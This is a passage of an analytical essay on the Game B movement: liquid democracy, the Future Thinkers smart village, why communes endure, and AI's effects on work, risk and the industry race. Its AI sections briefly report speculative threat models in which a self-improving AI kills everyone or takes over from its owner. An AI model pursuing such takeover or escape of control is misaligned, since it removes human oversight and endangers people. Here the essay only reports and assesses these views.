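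Rutt also discussed liquid democracy, a voting system meant to improve on the present one. Voters can vote on an issue directly or give their vote on any topic to someone else, and they can take it back at any time. A voter might give her vote on schools to a teacher she trusts and her vote on hospitals to a nurse, and keep her vote on taxes. The nurse can then pass all the votes she holds to someone who knows more.

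Votes can become concentrated in a few people this way. Germany's Pirate Party began using liquid democracy online in 2010, and a linguistics professor, Martin Haase, became its most powerful delegate without holding any party office. Delegation can also make decisions worse. Suppose 101 voters judge a question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, the group will be right only 80 per cent of the time.

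Delegates also have a great deal to read. Rutt's remedy is to pay them, which he proposes in another essay that the hosts linked to, *Making Liquid Democracy Work – Pay The Delegates*. Pay would make delegates somewhat more like the politicians they were meant to improve on.

### What people built

Gilliland and Ivanova made the most concrete attempt themselves. They wanted a place in British Columbia where people could live, work and learn together. When Rutt interviewed them for The Jim Rutt Show's *The Future Thinkers Smart Village*, he called their plan "very much like a game B ProtoB project". In February 2021, according to Future Thinkers' *Smart Village Update* (2021), they planned to ask local radio stations for interviews to help them find land, and had read that owners or town governments sometimes donate it. No one seems to have donated any. After several months of looking for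 affordable land with the right zoning in the Kootenays, in the province's south-east, they widened the search and found 400 acres elsewhere with a golf course, an RV park and a private lake.

The hosts had until 18 June to buy the land. On 1 June, as Future Thinkers (2021) announced, they began selling NFTs, which are unique digital certificates on a blockchain. Each buyer got a piece of digital art, membership of the village's online network and the promise of a real tree in their name. According to a later update on the Future Thinkers campaign page, the project reached its goal of $2 million, with $830,000 "raised" and $1.17 million "financed", which presumably means borrowed. The hosts bought the land that summer and started on the infrastructure before putting up any buildings.

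About a year later they were still working on a name for their "regenerative / protopian / civium / game B / smart village", according to a post listed beside Future Thinkers' *Hard Lessons From The First Year at The Village*. For the 2023 season they invited volunteers to camp and play golf in return for building work. By June 2026, the project's page on Future Thinkers described a 400-acre campsite, golf course and RV resort near the town of Clearwater. Visitors could book a camping stay or an RV site for the season. The hosts had not announced any retreats yet, had closed the work-stay programme and were looking for private investors and lenders.

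The project has kept 400 acres going for five years, which is an achievement, though five years is not long for a village. By its own description, it is a holiday business that its owners hope to develop into a community, so it doesn't yet show whether 150 people can live by Game B principles. It has also depended on lenders, investors and the 2021 craze for digital art, all of which belong to Game A. Rutt and Hall might not have minded, since The Jim Rutt Show's *EP26 Jordan Hall on the Game B Emergence* (2019) lists "parasitizing Game A to boot up Game B" among its topics.

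Hall's own project, Civium, doesn't seem to have got as far as buying land. In essays from 2020, he argued that people crowd into cities because large populations produce more ideas and wealth per person, and that online collaboration could bring the same benefit to people in small communities. Remote work spread that year, but most remote workers still live in or near cities. On Denizen, Rutt twice invited Hall to explain Civium, but Hall talked about theory, parenting and Twitter.

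Rutt told the same interviewer that the Game B Facebook group had grown to several thousand members, and that many of the younger ones wanted to start ProtoBs. As of late 2026, no lasting settlement of close to 150 people appears to have resulted.

### What holds a community together?

By 2025 Hall had become a Christian and had a new explanation for why such groups fall apart. Rutt was an unlikely convert. In *EP 332 Worldviews*, he recalled deciding at 11, after researching the world's religions at the library, that religion is "bullshit".

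Hall and Rutt argued about this in *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show. Rutt asked about a commune of 150 people or fewer that takes community seriously but recognizes no god or other outside symbol. Hall said that such people are usually worshipping something without being honest about it, perhaps money, reason, race or a guru, and that this is why so many of these groups collapse. Others, he said, are coasting on an earlier faith.

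Rutt thought members could instead agree on a list of perhaps four or five principles and revise them with experience. His own top principle was to increase human well-being while leaving nature enough to flourish. Different communities could try different lists and compare results, an approach he called coherent pluralism. Hall replied that this was worship too, and that in a thousand years people might remember Game B's followers as worshippers of the god Coherent Pluralism. Rutt was willing to call his list a religion with a "mini doctrine", but he insisted that it was a hypothesis that could be wrong.

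If any shared purpose counts as worship, Hall can explain every outcome by saying that a secular commune that lasted worshipped its principles and one that failed worshipped something it didn't acknowledge. His claim is testable only if worship means roughly what people do in a church, and there is decent evidence for that version. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 communes from the nineteenth-century United States. After twenty years, 39 per cent of the religious ones still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. In a later study of 83 communes, he and Eric Bressler found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, such as giving up alcohol or meat, but that similar demands didn't help secular communes last longer.

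This weakens the case for Rutt's short list, because the secular communes had plenty of principles. Robert Owen's followers at New Harmony, Indiana, wrote several constitutions and broke up after about two years. Faith may not be the whole explanation, though. Several of the longest-lived religious communes consisted of German immigrants who already knew one another and shared a language that their neighbours didn't speak. Some secular communes have lasted too. Twin Oaks, an income-sharing commune in Virginia with roughly a hundred members, dates from 1967. Most Israeli kibbutzim are secular, and the oldest dates from 1910, although most have given up equal pay.

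Rutt admitted to Hall that growing beyond 150 people was "a much more difficult question". The Hutterites, a Christian farming people in the United States and Canada, have perhaps come closest to answering it. They own property in common, and when a colony approaches 150 people they buy more land and split in two. They now have more than 500 colonies and about 50,000 members. Their network is close to the one Rutt had in mind, but it depends on a strict shared faith, and nearly all its members were born into it.

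## Did advanced technology and AI make the change urgent?

The Hutterites took about 150 years to build their network of colonies. Hall and Rutt didn't think the rest of humanity could wait that long, and technology was a large part of the reason. AI was only one of the technologies they had in mind. It came up several times in the interviews, but no episode was about it.

### What the episodes said

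In 2017 Hall cited Facebook as a machine that manipulates its users, but he also expected machines to be part of the remedy. On Future Thinkers, he said the groups forming around a problem would include humans and "increasingly capable machines". He didn't explain how a machine would take part or whose interests it would serve. He also called the children born since about 2000 "the last human generation", and neither host asked what he meant.

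Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers that Facebook earns more from advertisers the longer people stay, so it uses AI and constant testing to find out what keeps each person looking. For one user it's photos of friends having fun without her, and for another it's political fights. He thought the misery this caused was a by-product of trying to make money, not something anyone at the company wanted.

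He also imagined people using genetic engineering to become remorseless calculators, and AI to become even better at beating one another. He argued that once people can redesign their own minds, they have to ask why they want to win.

Schmachtenberger thought AI, biological weapons and nanotechnology all raised the same problem, because people would make the choices they have always made but with far more power. The rivalry argument therefore doesn't depend on AI. He added that nobody keeps a technological lead for long after using it, because copying is easier than inventing. He expected AI to spread as nuclear weapons had, from one country to several.

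Rutt's episodes seem to have covered AI even less. The description of the first episode, Future Thinkers' *Game B*, mentions attractors and preparing for collapse. In its summary of the second, Future Thinkers (2020) mentions AI only to say that Rutt had worked on evolutionary AI, in which programs improve through variation and selection.

### The truck driver's problem

Hall said most about AI in the deep code episodes, when Gilliland asked how all this would help a truck driver. Hall answered that self-driving trucks would "very soon" make the driver's skills obsolete. He compared retraining as a programmer to jumping from one sinking island to another. Programming would last longer than many jobs, but the best programmers would automate the work of the others. He expected doctors' work to be automated too, along with plumbing, which robots would do, and physics, which AI would do.

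Hall pointed out that "calculator" was once the job title of a person who did sums. He thought schools still prepare people for that sort of work by teaching facts and routines. That is fine in a world that hardly changes, where a family can go on growing yams as its ancestors did. The faster the world changes, the more people need the general ability to learn, which Hall identified with his six-step cycle and considered the best protection against rapid change.

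He was right that programming wasn't safe, but he had the order wrong. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. The company hoped to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. About two million people drive heavy trucks in the United States, and most of them haven't yet faced the disruption that Hall, in the late 2010s, thought was close.

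Programmers faced it first. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not reverse a larger share of them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Some of that gap arises because coding is only part of a project. People also have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it. If writing code takes half the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55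 per cent as long as before.

Gilliland came closer than Hall to seeing the order in which work would be automated. He mentioned music software that could improvise a jazz solo at the push of a button, and said he would have expected artistic work to be automated last. Producing music, pictures and text has proved easier to automate than driving through traffic or fixing a pipe.

Wider job figures give Hall some support. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study lists AI as a possible cause, though higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could also explain part of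 the gap.

The shortfall comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs, so it presumably falls hardest on people looking for a first office job. Hall thought their generation learned together by instinct, but if employers aren't hiring them, that talent hasn't protected them.

That is a problem for his advice to the truck driver. Hall gave a good reason to think learning would stay useful, since every other skill depends on it, but no reason to think machines would be bad at it. Few people are better at learning difficult things than research mathematicians. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that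 he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Retraining helps a worker only for as long as the new job lasts. Someone who retrains for two years gets three years of work if AI takes over the job five years from now, and none if it does so in one. Even the jobs that are hardest for AI could eventually be taken over. Hall's argument was stronger outside the economy. He said that the same ability helps people to be good friends and parents, and it is no less valuable for that because a machine can prove theorems.

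### Rutt's list of risks

By 2023 Rutt was writing his own software around language models, including a tool to help screenwriters. In Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), he gave six risks from AI and added a seventh as he talked:

1. An AI slightly smarter than people designs a smarter successor, and after many rounds the result kills everyone. He said the usual estimate for AI of that kind was about 20 years.
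2. People do harm with the AI they already have, for example by building a police state on facial recognition.
3. AI speeds up Game A, including the damage it does.
4. People hand over more and more decisions and forget how to make them.
5. Data centres, chip factories and power plants gradually crowd out living things.
6. Software comes between people and reality, and between one person and another.
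7. One company gets so far ahead in producing films, books and other intellectual work that nobody can catch up.

The third risk, which Rutt took from Schmachtenberger, bears most directly on Game B because it leaves less time to build an alternative. But Rutt thought Schmachtenberger underrated how much AI would also help outsiders, including people working on alternatives to Game A. Anyone would be able to run and modify open models, which Rutt expected to trail the big companies' best models by about six months. That was a good forecast, since the best open models are still only some months behind.

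He dismissed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, comparing it to "a mouse pissing on the blade of a bulldozer". He also predicted that within about two years people would use the internet through personal AI agents, which would remove advertisements and force websites to charge for access. Many people now use AI to summarize the web, but Google and Meta still get most of their revenue from advertising.

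### Hall's case for personal AI

Hall set out his current view on The Jim Rutt Show in April 2025. Rutt asked what made AI worse than nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or the long-lasting pollutants known as forever chemicals. Hall replied that AI, unlike a chemical, speeds up the making of its successors. If AI lets programmers work three times as fast, they can use the time saved to build an AI that lets them work ten times as fast, without any machine having to redesign itself.

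AI does help to improve AI, but this feedback loop accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find by more than the remaining improvements have become harder to find. The gap between the amount of code written and the amount of software released suggests that much of the gain is lost before it can contribute to the next improvement.

Hall expected that if only companies and governments managed AI, power would concentrate in the people closest to it. A programmer who could afford a tool that multiplied his output by a hundred would drive out one whose tool multiplied it by three. This matched Rutt's old fear of neofeudalism, in which lords own the resources, knights have the best tools, and most people live on welfare. Hall thought it would be worse than medieval feudalism, because a medieval king at least owed something to God and people could see when he broke his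 word. Rutt doubted that superintelligence would arrive as early as 2027 or 2028, but thought it might by 2035 or 2045. Its first owner might then rule the other lords until the AI took over from its owner.

Hall's remedy has two parts. First, he wants people to stop arguing over whether the market or the state should govern AI and let the commons govern it. By the commons he means more than shared land or software. He regards it as what was left of the church as private property and government spread, and he wants groups of people with a serious common purpose to decide how humanity lives with AI.

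The second part is about alignment, or getting an AI to act on the right values. Hall said that an AI can be aligned only with something that has a soul. He concluded that each person should have their own AI, because a person has a soul and "humanity" doesn't.

Rutt objected that a society could have a soul in Aristotle's sense, roughly the organizing principle of a living thing, because it also has processes that hold it together and correct it when it drifts. Hall replied, "You could say that, but you'd be wrong." He distinguished a community, whose shared practices make it a whole, from a society, which remains when a community loses its soul and only procedures hold people together. He conceded that AI could in principle be aligned with a community, but said it could not be aligned with a society.

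Rutt was delighted with this answer, though it didn't really meet his objection. Hall had defined a society as a group without a soul, so it lacks one by definition. Rutt's question was whether real countries fit that definition, and Hall would have needed evidence to answer it.

A better argument for Hall's conclusion doesn't rely on souls. Suppose three people rank three policies. Ann's order is A, B, C, Ben's is B, C, A, and Carl's is C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so an AI told to do what the group wants would have no definite instruction to follow. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to align AI with humanity. But three members of the same church could disagree in this way, and even one person can have conflicting wishes, so the argument doesn't support Hall's distinction between communities and societies.

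Hall tried to address this last point by proposing an AI that would run on hardware in its owner's home and learn from the details of the owner's life. It would screen every call and message and act as a "wisdom coach", helping its owner work out what they value and live by it. He thought people would choose it over a big company's AI because it would know them better and so work better. He also thought it would be affordable, since others could copy a breakthrough for perhaps a thousandth of its original cost. Friends of his were already running the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on a large computer of their own. He said a first product could be ready in a year if people chose to build it.

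Rutt liked the idea but wanted more emphasis on connecting the agents. He reminded Hall that they had talked in 2013 about "info agents" that would sit on people's shoulders and talk to one another. Rutt thought a network of agents whose owners trust one another would protect people better than a single agent could. Hall agreed, but said the network had to start with individuals who know what they value.

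Neither of them mentioned that an AI that coaches its owner may end up aligned mostly with itself, because it helps to form the values it then follows. Bad owners are a more serious problem. Hall expects ethical people with personal AIs to cooperate, but anyone could have one, including people who would like to start a pandemic. Hall treats the easy copying that his plan relies on as good news, though Schmachtenberger had warned about it.

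He also gave the plan a political form in GreenPill Podcast's *Pathways to Commons-Based Sovereignty*, where he proposed a federation of small local groups as the alternative to a world run by one power or a few. He thought very little time was left, and said it was the "11th hour, 59 minutes".

### The race between AI companies

AI companies offer a good test of the claim that competitors can't restrain themselves. In the 2025 conversation, Hall cited a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI, which people justified by saying that China would win otherwise. He called this Moloch, a nickname for the multipolar trap. Several companies have since said publicly that they would like to slow down, so the test is whether anything has helped them do it.

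The United States government has got furthest. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

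The Paris Call of 9 November is weaker. Its signatories included six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

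Neither agreement limits how powerful a company may make its AI, or how fast. At best, they reduce the harm that a given amount of power does. That is still useful, and the rivalry argument left out this possibility. But in the earlier game of two countries, restraint was worthwhile only when somebody caught and punished most cheats. Auditors may catch a company that breaks its word, but a voluntary commitment leaves the consequences unclear.

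The most awkward case for defenders of existing institutions is a lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

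Antitrust law exists to keep companies competing, so a Game A institution may punish the restraint that Schmachtenberger says Game A can't produce. But a lawsuit is only an accusation, and governments can change the rules. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Such guidance would be a routine, partial fix of the kind existing institutions often manage.

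So the events of autumn 2026 support the guests' view that rivalry makes restraint hard and that institutions move more slowly than the technology, but not the stronger view that institutions cannot cope. The auditors have barely started, and the Accord came from a government that badly wants to beat China.

Hall and Rutt's own idea for slowing the race has a worse record. They hoped that the most talented AI researchers would stop working for the "oligarchs" and organize as ethical communities. Hall thought the right people for this were those who had joined OpenAI early to build something good, and whose hopes the company had since betrayed. Some of OpenAI's staff did leave, partly because they were worried about safety, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which is now one of the strongest competitors in the race.

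In 2023 Rutt said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that he had looked for arguments against Game B while preparing to present it to a possible funder, and had found one he couldn't answer. Countries that fear attack need growing economies and the latest technology, so none of them can safely leave Game A first. People would need what he called deep peace, in which nobody considers war. He suggested that this might require an end to all government secrets and a shared readiness to stop any country that broke the peace, but admitted he didn't know how to get there. If governments believe that AI will decide the next war, the race to develop it makes Game B harder to start as well as more urgent.
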